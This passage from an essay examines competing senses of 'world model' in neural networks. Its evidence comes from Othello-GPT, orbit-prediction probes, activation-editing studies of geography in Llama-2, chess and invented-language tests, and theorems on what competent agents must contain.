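Vafa and colleagues also tested the two original Othello-GPT networks, one trained on random legal games and the other on games from human tournaments. The random-game network scored almost perfectly, with 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The tournament network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures.

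Again, a faulty world model need not be the whole reason for the compression score of zero. The tournament network learned to predict what people play, and two orders of moves that reach the same position may suggest different players with different habits, so a good predictor should continue them differently. But the network also did badly on the detour test. With no detours, all of its games were legal. When each move had a 1% chance of being swapped for another legal move, only 66% of its games were legal, and at 10% only 5% were. The random-game network kept at least 97% of its games legal even when half the moves were swapped.

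The tournament network passes the tests for the two weaker senses of "world model". The two networks perform similarly on the older diagnostics, which include a probe for the board, and the edits in *Emergent World Representations* affected the tournament network's predicted moves too. It therefore has a decodable world model and at least a partial causal one, but not a coherent one. If one researcher says "This network has a world model" because of the edits and another denies it because of the detours, they can both be right in their own senses of the term, and neither needs to revise any belief about the network.

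The study's only results for general language models come from small seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. The researchers also gave it pairs of different clue sets that left the same seatings open, and asked after each set whether each of five further statements could be true. GPT-4's answers matched on all five statements for only 21% of the pairs, which is what we would expect if they matched about 73% of the time on each statement (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21). The best of the eight models tested, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, reached 53%. All eight are very old by now, so we can conclude little about today's models from this result. But it shows that a model can solve complete puzzles reliably and still handle incomplete ones inconsistently.

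### A bag of local rules

The random-game Othello-GPT passes every test so far, yet its internal workings are untidy. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report from a training programme led by Neel Nanda, concluded that the network probably updates the board by combining many rules that each apply to a small area, rather than by using a single compact procedure.

One of these rules is roughly "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent". This is often right, but it fails when one of those discs already belonged to the other player. The network's internal board is then wrong until later layers correct it.

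Other rules concern legal moves. In all, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal, about 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers looked for individual units in the network that respond to small groups of these patterns. In three of the middle layers, units tied to a single move covered 75% of the patterns almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Switching such units off in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Some units respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which helps because corner squares are rarely playable early on. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) has since automated the search for rule-like units by fitting decision trees to them.

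The researchers say they can't rule out a succinct algorithm alongside the rules. Even if there is none, the rules may not count against a world model. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also becomes a long series of local checks once it runs on a processor. If the checks happened at once, as they largely do inside a network, an observer might see no algorithm in them. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole set of rules.

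Another comment gives an architectural reason to expect something like this. The obvious way to compute an Othello position is to update the board after every move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it can't pass a finished board from a late layer to an early layer at the next move. So it has to work out much of the position in parallel from partial results, and approximate rules that correct one another may be close to the best available method.

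How the network computes the board doesn't matter under the definition of a coherent world model. The random-game network almost always treats the same position alike and different positions differently, so its bag of rules counts as a coherent world model. The rules matter more to someone who expects a world model to extend to new cases. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell compares them to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets fairly well but weren't simple, and says the rules could not easily be adapted to a 10×10 board. A person who had learned the game on the usual board would need about a minute to adjust, but Othello-GPT can't be tested on the larger board as it stands, because its vocabulary has only 60 squares.

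### Maps, orreries and simulators

Mitchell's complaint points to a stronger sense of the term. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes the mental models that people seem to use as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", which capture causal structure and yield predictions. Quanta Magazine compares a world model to a "computational snow globe", in which a system can try out a decision before acting on it. The corresponding ability is counterfactual competence, which a system has in a domain if it correctly answers questions about what would happen under changes or actions it has not encountered.

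Mitchell also reports a scale that MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed for sorting models by the questions they can help answer. The lowest level is a look-up table, which holds fixed answers to fixed questions. The next level is a map. We can use a map of the solar system to find which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. For that we could use an orrery, a clockwork model with planets that turn at the right relative speeds. The highest level is a simulator, which also includes the forces that move the planets.

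Suppose the Sun's mass suddenly rose by 5%. If we treat Earth's present orbit as a circle, Newton's laws imply that Earth would move onto a slightly smaller, oval orbit with a year of about 332 days. We can't work this out from an orrery, because its maker cut the gears for a 365-day year and no part of it represents the Sun's mass.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg place their definition at the level of the map. In early 2025 Mitchell put word vectors' geographical structure at the same level, and compared a language model's ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery. Mitchell knew of little evidence at the time for anything like a detailed causal simulator. Mitchell also acknowledges that a person has to read a map or turn the handle of an orrery, and that nobody has a good account of what plays that part inside a network or a brain.

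These two stronger senses are independent of each other. An orrery is coherent, since the same arrangement of planets always leads to the same later arrangements, but it can't show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. A person might correctly say what a heavier Sun would do to Earth's year and still give inconsistent answers about Saturn.

Even the word "coherence" has more than one meaning here. The 2026 survey *Agentic World Modeling* uses "long-horizon coherence" to mean that a chain of predictions stays usable as it grows longer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets a chain of 100 steps entirely right only 37% of the time. It would do badly on this measure even if it were coherent in the sense of always treating two routes to the same state alike.

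### From orbits to forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on planetary orbits had learned more than an orrery represents. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. It predicted positions very accurately in solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999. Its average squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay put.

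Kepler could also predict orbits, using the geometry of ellipses. Newton's theory explained them by forces, which could then be used for other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether the network more closely resembled Kepler's account or Newton's. They used what they call an inductive bias probe, which gives a trained network a small amount of data on a new task and tests how it generalises. If the network organises orbits by the quantities in Newton's theory (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), it should easily learn new tasks that depend on those quantities in a simple way.

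They trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets of this kind, with 100 examples each. The copies often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. Next, they trained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the bodies. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). By contrast, a very simple method that received the true masses and positions led the same program to Newton's law all five times.

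The main version of this test is harder than it looks, because a planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit. A heavy planet and a light one that start with the same position and velocity follow almost the same path, so nobody could work out the planets' masses from most of the training data. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying the force at two points on each test orbit, so that only the distance was left to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move and their paths reveal the masses. The formula implied by its answers, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), was still wrong.

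So the orbit network is at best an orrery. Whether it has a "world model" depends on whether the term requires representing the forces or only predicting the planets' positions accurately.

Vafa and colleagues used the same method on networks trained on Othello. They gave every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained each network on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it applied the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones, where 1 is perfect. A transformer without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so Othello training did not improve either score.

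Training on Othello did help with more natural tasks. When the networks had to learn which colour had more discs on the board, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. The researchers stress that models with better probe scores tended to transfer better to tasks like this, but here the trained transformer did better despite having the worse probe score. Training had evidently produced something useful about the board that the tests with arbitrary labels did not detect.

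They have a plausible idea of what it was. Networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This resembles the Connect-4 problem, since a network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need the full position.

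### Tests on more recent models

The orbit study includes a small experiment on three general models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet circling a sun, along with an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The outcome was the strength of the gravitational force, but the prompt didn't say so.

Anyone who thinks of gravity can find the answer. In the paper's example, the outcome is 2.9077 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and 2.9093 × 10⁻⁵ a little later, when it is at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.02118 and 0.02119, which are equal apart from rounding. Dividing this constant by the squared distance at any other point gives the missing value there. But across five solar systems, most of the models' predictions were poor.

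All three models had certainly encountered Newton's law in their training text and could have recited it, but they mostly failed to recognise that it applied. The experiment was small, each prompt had hundreds of numbers to fill in, and these are no longer the strongest models. But it distinguishes being able to state a law from using it unprompted, which a physics quiz would not do.

In a newer kind of test, language models write simulators. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tests five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on writing simulators of games and of social and cultural situations, with explicit states, actions and transition probabilities. The researchers first check whether each simulator runs and is internally consistent. For games, they then compare it with a reference model, up to three transitions from the start. Coverage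 measures how much of the reference model the simulator reproduces, and precision measures how much of the simulator matches the reference model.

We therefore need to say which system we are talking about. A language model that can write and run a program might correctly work out the effect of a heavier Sun, even if nothing in its activations resembles a simulation of the solar system. The model and the program together would then have counterfactual competence about orbits. Whether the model itself "has a world model" would depend on whether we count a program it writes when it needs one.

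### What a competent agent must contain

The evidence discussed so far comes from particular networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, meaning an approximation of the transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They explicitly distinguish this sense of "world model" from its use for representations of the current state, as in the work on Othello-GPT and the Llama-2 map.

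The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and never acts at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen at some point, then be in the hall at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the depth of the goal. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

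√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, and we want to find out this number just by watching the robot. We give it a goal that it can pursue by raising its left arm, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pushes, or its right arm, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When k is 50, a competent robot raises its right arm, and when k is 90, it raises its left. It switches at around 70, so we can infer the probability without looking inside the robot or even letting it push the door.

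For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so a competent agent may have learned almost nothing about rare events. A second theorem covers agents that are good only at goals they can reach with their next action. Such an agent's choices provide no information about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is perfect.

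Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the assumptions. The result still holds if the agent sees only part of the state. It also holds if the agent sometimes acts at random, provided δ is below one half. The estimate is then less accurate for a given depth. Cifuentes also proves a version for agents that are competent at a much smaller set of goals.

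The theorem shows that an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that someone who questioned the agent about enough goals could reconstruct the transition function. An enormous table that listed the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, though no part of it would be a model that the agent consults. So the result doesn't really refute Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations. It does mean that such an agent still needs as much information as a model would hold. The theorem also doesn't imply that a linear probe would find that information, or that editing some internal state would change the agent's plans.

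The Manhattan results are consistent with the theorem. The shortest-path network planned superbly with a poor map, but it did not meet the theorem's conditions. It was competent at one kind of goal, driving efficiently from a given start to a given destination. The theorem also requires competence at goals that involve odd routes and unhelpful turns, and in the detour test, the network could not handle these. An agent that met the conditions would determine the street map exactly, because in a city where every legal turn succeeds, each transition probability is 0 or 1, so the error limit is zero.

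Nobody has shown that a language model meets the theorem's conditions in the open-ended world, which is not a finite environment with fixed probabilities. The theorem is more useful for narrow domains. Anyone who accepts that a model can reliably reach nearly any goal in a particular warehouse or game, over many steps, must also accept that its behaviour encodes how that domain works. A sceptic who denies this should look for goals that the model fails to reach.

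## A 2023 exchange restated without the term "world model"

In October 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark released their probing results on Llama-2, writing in the abstract that the models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, published a reply. He wrote that he had "little doubt in the results", and he agreed with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that it all depends on what one means by a "model". But he sharply disagreed with the argument, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models".

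If the dispute were merely verbal, it should have ended once Marcus accepted the results and noticed that "world model" was ambiguous. Chalmers's method of elimination can show whether he had anything left to disagree about.

### What remains without the disputed words

Suppose we bar "world model", "represent" and "semantic", along with "map" and plain "model", which both sides use as near-synonyms. Marcus can still state his complaint. "Semantic model" was his name for what the networks lack, but he also describes what such a model would let a system do, and that description doesn't need the barred words. The system could use it for other purposes, such as navigation or robotics, and could rely on it to answer new kinds of question. For example, it could look at an invented map and say which country a traveller must cross to get from one kingdom to another.

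Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who wrote *Rebooting AI* with Marcus, emailed more precise objections, which the reply quotes. The table sorts the claims from both sides into groups. In the middle group, the barred words appear in quotation marks.

| Group | Sentence | Where the parties stand |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed by both | A linear function of the activations predicts where places are, far better than chance. | Both accept it. |
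| Agreed by both | The same function puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. | The paper's own figure shows it. |
| Agreed by both | Simple word statistics also contain some geography. | Both cite earlier work. |
| Agreed by both | A good probe score does not show that the network uses the information. | Both say so. |
| Differing only over a word | The network has a "map" or a "world model". | True if readable positions are enough, false if the system must also consult them. |
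| Differing only over a word | The activations "represent" places. | True if reliable correlation is enough, false if use is necessary. |
| Differing over a fact | Large language models hold no more geography than older text-based methods found. | The critics suspect so. The paper calls the older results fairly weak. |
| Differing over a fact | The network relies on these positions when it answers questions about places. | The paper conjectures it. The critics doubt it. |
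| Differing over a fact | It uses even the misplaced positions to work out distances. | Davis bets against it. The paper takes no position. |
| Differing over a fact | Its longitudes run along a line that never joins up. | Davis asserts it. The paper takes no position. |
| Differing over a fact | ChatGPT cannot reliably report the pieces left in the middle of a chess game. | The reply conjectures it. The paper takes no position. |

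Gurnee and Tegmark more or less confirmed that the dispute over "world models" is verbal when they replaced "literal world models" with "basic ingredients of a world model" in a later version of their abstract. They could make that concession without withdrawing any of their measurements.

The word "represent" is harder to set aside. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies a version of the use condition: a correspondence with the world counts as representation only if the system's success depends on it. On that account, Marcus is right that correlating with space is not enough to represent it. But whether a network exploits the correspondence is a fact about the network, so the question about "represent" becomes the one covered in the rows about use.

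The factual disagreements are also rather one-sided. Gurnee and Tegmark write that they "conjecture, but do not show" that the positions underlie a fuller causal model, which the network uses for prediction. Someone could accept all their measurements and still make the same bet as Davis. So Marcus was arguing partly against their conjecture and partly against what others might conclude from a paper that was, in his words, "lighting X on fire".

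Barenholtz's comparison of Llama-2 with averaged word vectors has already answered one of the factual questions in the table. In 2023, Marcus said only that it was "not even clear" that large models did better than averaged word vectors. That doubt was reasonable then, but the comparison shows that large models do better.

### The bet about distances

Davis proposed taking one of the cities that the probe places in the Atlantic and asking the system how far that city is from one the probe places correctly. He would "bet very long odds" that the system doesn't use the misplaced position to answer, and he thought such a result would be evidence that it doesn't use the positions at all.

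Suppose a probe puts Newark, New Jersey, at 50° west, when it is at 74° west. Newark is about 1,100 km from Chicago, but the misplaced point is about 3,100 km from Chicago. Davis is wrong if the model gives the distance between the two cities as 3,100 km, and right if it gives 1,100 km.

Winning would not fully prove his point, though, because the mistake may come from the probe rather than the network. If a network's activations for "Birmingham" leave open whether the name refers to the English city, at 2° west, or the one in Alabama, at 87° west, a probe that minimises squared error may predict a point midway between them. That point is at about 44° west, in the middle of the ocean, even if the network itself places nothing there. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect a related problem with their own probes, which may find features the network has learned but memorise the conversion from the network's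 coordinates to human ones.

So an answer of 1,100 km could mean that the network uses no positions, or that it uses an accurate position that the probe decoded incorrectly. Davis wrote that anyone who denied that the result was evidence would have to explain why, and this ambiguity would be a fair explanation.

A better test would change the position represented in the model's activations. If researchers shifted the activations for Newark to a position 24° farther east and the model's stated distance from Chicago grew by about 2,000 km, the network would be calculating with positions. No one appears to have published that experiment, though several published experiments are similar.

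Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to answer the charge of mere correlation. They gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of" and edited the activations at the city's name in the twelfth of 24 layers. When the edits moved a probe's estimate of the city's position away from the true position, the share of correct countries fell by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Moving the estimate towards the true position raised the share by only 0.2 points, which they suspect is because the model was already close to its best.

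The collapse is less informative than it looks, because pushing activations further from a target can damage them in many ways, and a damaged network would get countries wrong too. A more specific edit is more informative. Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, and random changes to the activations did not affect its accuracy. Then they gave Tokyo the position of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. Position seems to shift the scores somewhat in the right direction, but the model's other information about Tokyo outweighs it.

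Williams has two reservations about this study. One is that the names of neighbouring places also tend to appear together in text, so the edits may have moved Tokyo through a space of word statistics that merely resembles geography. To test this, researchers would have to adjust the activations towards each structure separately and compare the effects. They could do this wherever the two structures differ, as they probably do for Australia, whose name may well appear more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital.

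The other reservation is about scoring. GPT-Neo had learned only to predict text, so Williams would judge its answers by how probable they are rather than by whether they are true. If Poland quietly moved its capital to Kraków, the answer "Warsaw" would be false, but a model that gave it would still be correctly predicting what people usually write.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited activations in the 13-billion-weight Llama-2. As they moved the activations for Karl Popper along a direction for birth year, the model's answer changed from 1902 to 1929, then 1957, then 1968. They measured how consistently larger edits produced larger answers, with 1 as a perfect score. The average was 0.84 for birth years but only 0.55 for longitudes. The edits were not very selective either. Changing the birth year also shifted the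 stated year of death (0.68), though arguably it should, since lifespans are limited.

They end by asking whether the model will be wrong about who was born earlier if its activations for Einstein and Popper are in the wrong order along the birth-year direction. They don't answer this question, which is almost Davis's bet with years in place of kilometres.

Gurnee and Tegmark also made edits, each to a single unit. Fixing one time-related unit at different values changed the decade that the smallest Llama-2 predicted for a song, a film and a book. Setting a space-related unit to zero made "Europe" about seven times less likely as the next word in a sentence about Mount Etna. This sentence was among the most affected, so the typical effect was smaller.

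*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that similar edits can change a model's answer about where an object is in a described scene. The edits worked better for simple relations such as "left of" than for "in front of".

Together, these results count against the view that the positions do nothing, but they are compatible with the reply's more cautious wording, that the system "probably doesn't actually use (that much) downstream".

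Even a correct distance would be weak evidence that a network uses a map. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks on geometric calculations about 5,075 real cities. The networks received only the cities' code numbers and the results of the calculations, such as the distance between city 0865 and city 4879, and never the coordinates. A network trained on seven kinds of calculation arranged the cities into a recognisable world map.

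Park then added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic. The network could use them in its other calculations if it had learned about them from examples involving angles, but only for distances if it had learned about them from distances. In further runs with two kinds of calculation, a probe trained on real cities misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much when one of the two was distance as when neither was. So a network can hold a good map and still learn the distances to new cities without adding them to it.

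A low probe score for distance is weak evidence too. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a linear probe could read the coordinates of places from a model, but predicted the distance between two places with an R² of only 0.20. Davis could not take much comfort from this. On a flat map the distance is

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

and no weighted sum of the four coordinates equals it, so a linear probe would do badly even if the network held every coordinate perfectly.

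Tests of what models say about distances face a similar problem. *GPSBench* (2026) scores distance answers by their percentage error, but a model could get a low error by remembering distances it has read. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) avoids this by hiding a city's name. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on distances between known cities and "City 50337", then asked which city it was. They found that models can work out hidden facts of this kind, which suggests that distances and places are connected somewhere in the system. It is still unknown whether a wrong position would produce a wrong distance, so Davis's exact bet remains open.

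### A line or a loop

Davis also complained that the longitudes run from −180° to 180° "with no idea that it circles back on itself". On that scale, 179° east and 179° west differ by 358°, although points at those longitudes on the equator are only about 220 km apart.

This is a correct description of the probe, but the scale was the researchers' choice. Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe to predict numbers between −180 and 180, so its predictions would have fallen along a line whatever the activations were like. It is much the same mistake as concluding that Othello-GPT had no linear board because a probe for black and white discs failed. A fairer probe would aim at a point on a globe. With latitude φ and longitude λ, its targets would be

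x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ

and places on either side of the 180° line would get nearly the same three numbers.

Chen and colleagues raised the same problem and trained some of their probes to minimise distance over the Earth's surface instead. The resulting map looked more like the real one. For one of their two models, edits that used this probe raised the country classifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points more than edits that used an ordinary probe. Feuerstein and colleagues ordered places by longitude from a starting point other than the lowest value. They got a correlation of 0.93 and concluded that the model "may be capturing" the loop. Both results are suggestive, but neither establishes that a network represents Fiji, at 178° east, as next to Samoa, at 172° west.

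In the most careful test of this kind, *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They fitted a linear probe on all but one of the objects and used it to place the missing one on a sphere. In the best layers of six of the models, the typical error was 12° to 21°, compared with about 90° for random guesses.

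They also checked whether the models might instead hold a flat star chart. A flat chart needs a coordinate that jumps at the edge, as longitude does at 180°, and they found no such jump in the main components of the activations. So some language models can arrange places on a closed surface. Nobody seems to have run the same check on the Earth, where Davis's objection applies.

This result wouldn't necessarily impress Marcus, because word statistics can also produce closed shapes, such as the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues studied. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends their explanation to other symmetries, including that of the night sky. Whether longitude forms a loop is a good factual question, but the answer therefore favours neither side on whether the network goes beyond correlations.

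Another finding from the sky study favours Davis. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the only model in which Berdnikov and Liokumovich could hardly find the sphere. When they asked it directly for coordinates and let it reason, it placed over 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions, about as well as the other reasoning models in the study. Answers that precise can't come from a sphere with errors of 12° or more. They say they do not know what role the sphere plays for the models. Davis similarly suspected that a researcher could read the map of the Earth but that the system answered questions by other means.

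### The pieces left on the chessboard

Marcus turned from geography to chess because chatbots in 2023 still made illegal moves. He conjectured that after playing 37 moves of a game, ChatGPT could not reliably say how many white bishops were left or explain what had happened to a pawn taken a few moves earlier.

He anticipated that someone might find the board inside the network. "Maybe there is a state in game space represented", he wrote, but not a model that the system could use flexibly. Adam Karvonen did find such a state in a 2024 paper, which *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) cites as evidence similar to that from Othello-GPT. Karvonen trained a network to predict the next character in transcripts of real chess games, read the board from its activations with linear probes, and edited the board inside it. By the standards used for Othello-GPT, the network has a decodable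 and at least partly causal world model of chess.

It doesn't refute the conjecture, because Karvonen's network writes only chess moves and nobody can ask it about bishops. ChatGPT could answer the question, but a board inside Karvonen's network is weak evidence about what ChatGPT tracks.

The conjecture also needs to specify what success rate counts as "reliably". If a system gets each of the 64 squares right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it will report the whole board correctly only about half the time, since 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53. But a system with no information about the position would often guess the number of white bishops correctly, because there are nearly always zero, one or two.

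Two newer benchmarks come close to the right test. *ChessQA* (2025) includes a task, in short, medium and long versions, in which a model gets a starting position and a list of moves and must give the exact final position. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses ten million games and requires 75 labels after every move, 64 for the squares and the rest for facts such as whose turn it is and who may still castle.

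If a model reliably solves the long version of the ChessQA task, it has all the information it needs to count the bishops, and the conjecture is false for that model. If it fails, the conjecture may still be false, because a single wrong square counts as failure. Neither task involves stopping a game the model is playing to ask it about a captured pawn, so they don't test exactly what Marcus described.

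The ChessQA task also tells the model to work step by step, so it can write out the board as it goes. A current chatbot that can run code can more easily replay the moves with a short program and count the bishops exactly. The conjecture as Marcus worded it no longer holds for the chatbot and program together. He could fairly answer that the program, not the network, keeps track of the board. The two sides would then have a new disagreement about which system the conjecture was meant to cover, which they could settle by saying which one they mean.

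### Andrew Ng and Emily Bender

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, also used a board game to argue about language models in 2023. In a newsletter that Gupta and Pruthi quote, Ng said the work on Othello-GPT compellingly demonstrated that language models build world models. He wrote that they "figure out what the world really is like rather than blindly parrot words" and that they understand the world "to some extent". This seems to contradict Bender directly.

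To restate this exchange, we have to avoid the terms "world model", "understand", "parrot" and "meaning". Ng's evidence is that the activations of a network trained only on lists of moves track the board, and that changing those activations changes the network's moves. Bender claims that a system trained only on text has no way to connect words with things outside language, and does not intend to tell anybody anything.

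Bender and Alexander Koller made the same point with a thought experiment. As Williams retells it, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages, and starts answering one of them. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot link the word to one.

These two positions don't conflict about Othello-GPT. Ng does not say that the network intends anything by its moves, and he grants that there is no agreed scientific test of whether a system really understands. He and Bender apply "understand" to different things, and once each has specified which, they have no measurement of Othello-GPT to disagree about. A dispute would remain only if the word is a bedrock concept for either of them.

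The diagnosis fits language models in general less well, because Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when an islander needed help with something quite unlike the earlier messages. Ng could dispute that prediction.

Ng's remarks about Othello-GPT would lead to a different argument if Marcus were responding instead of Bender. Marcus would want to know whether the network could use its internal representation of the board to answer a new kind of question, and a good enough test could change his mind or Ng's. But even if a system counted every bishop correctly, Bender would have no reason to think that it meant anything by the number.

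## The remaining disagreement about generalization

Part of the disagreement between Ng and Marcus can be stated without using "world model" or "understand". It concerns whether training a network on text produces procedures that stay correct on problems unlike those in the training data, and if so, on how wide a range of such problems. Ng and Marcus could both learn something about this by giving a network a new kind of question.

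Most of the remaining disagreement is about how widely the procedures that models learn generalize. Othello-GPT predicted legal moves on boards that no game can reach, so training sometimes produces procedures that generalize widely. It does not always do so, since the Manhattan network usually failed to navigate after one detour and the orbit network did not learn Newton's forces.

### The argument from the training objective

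Some sceptics think the way engineers train the models already answers the question. A language model "only predicts the next token", they say, so it must fail when a problem calls for anything more. The argument needs four premises:

1. Training changes the network only to make it better at predicting the next token of a text.
2. The objective that shaped a system fully describes what the system does.
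3. Predicting the next token takes nothing beyond regularities in the training text.
4. A system that relies only on such regularities is correct only on problems that resemble the training text.

Millière and Buckner's "redescription fallacy" applies to the first two premises. The first is false of any current chatbot because of its later training. The second treats what training rewarded as if it were what training produced. A school might reward pupils only for right answers to multiplication questions. If one pupil memorises the tables and another learns long multiplication, both get the same reward, and we can't tell from it which of them can work out 347 × 892.

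The third and fourth premises both use the word "regularities", but no single meaning of the word makes both premises true. Suppose the training text contains many sums of two six-digit numbers. There are 810 billion possible pairs, so the text can include only a small fraction of them, and a network with limited storage will predict the rest better if it learns to add. If addition doesn't count as a regularity in the text, the third premise is false, because good prediction takes more than regularities. If it does count, the fourth is false, because addition also works for sums that nobody has written down.

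This reply shows only that next-token training could produce a general procedure. Whether it does varies from case to case. *Absurd World* (2026) describes an experiment in which smaller models extrapolated to unseen cases of artificial arithmetic tasks, while larger ones memorized their examples. When the task also required recalling facts, models of every size failed to generalize. By contrast, Millière and Buckner cite a study in which models that had seen only sentences with the subject right next to the verb still matched the two correctly when many words separated them.

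Some arguments from a system's design are good. For example, Millière and Buckner point out that complexity theory gives provable limits on what a transformer can compute. But those limits depend on how people run the transformer. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that transformers can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write out intermediate steps than when they must answer at once.

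### Following the rules of an invented language

Zimmerman and colleagues designed their invented languages so that familiar word patterns would point away from the right answer. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model that had only been pretrained, and a Qwen model with and without written reasoning.

The first group of tasks tests whether a model merely repeats odd material from its prompt. The first prompt calls for an ordinary English story. The second also calls for an English story but lists pairs of letters that are rare in English. The third presents the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and calls for a story of about 20 sentences in that language. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list of rare pairs.

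| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs listed, English requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Qwen's low score with reasoning on is an artefact, because the output included its reasoning in English. Without that text, the score is 62.9%. Four of the five therefore used the letter pairs far more when the instructions called for them than when the prompt only mentioned them. Llama's last two results were statistically indistinguishable.

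In the second group, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". In a revised prompt, the extra verb also had to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb and feel random. All the models then chose verb pairs less similar in meaning. A sceptic might reply that a prompt about randomness simply makes unusual words more likely, and this experiment doesn't fully rule that out.

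The translation tasks are harder to explain away. In one, the first language marks the past tense with "-qw", the present with "-jx" and the future with "-kz", while the second marks the past with "-jx", the present with "-kz" and the future with "-qw". A model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. This task has about 15 such constraints. Another has about 17, and its correct answers consist mostly of numbers and punctuation that don't appear in the prompt.

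On that last task, Qwen with reasoning on had a median similarity of 0.65 to the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen with reasoning on also translated some passages exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues then looked for simpler explanations in the training data. They searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. They also had a program that predicts text from word sequences in those collections continue 12 versions of the translation prompts. It produced a correct token for only one. The second test is a good control because it applies surface statistics directly to the task.

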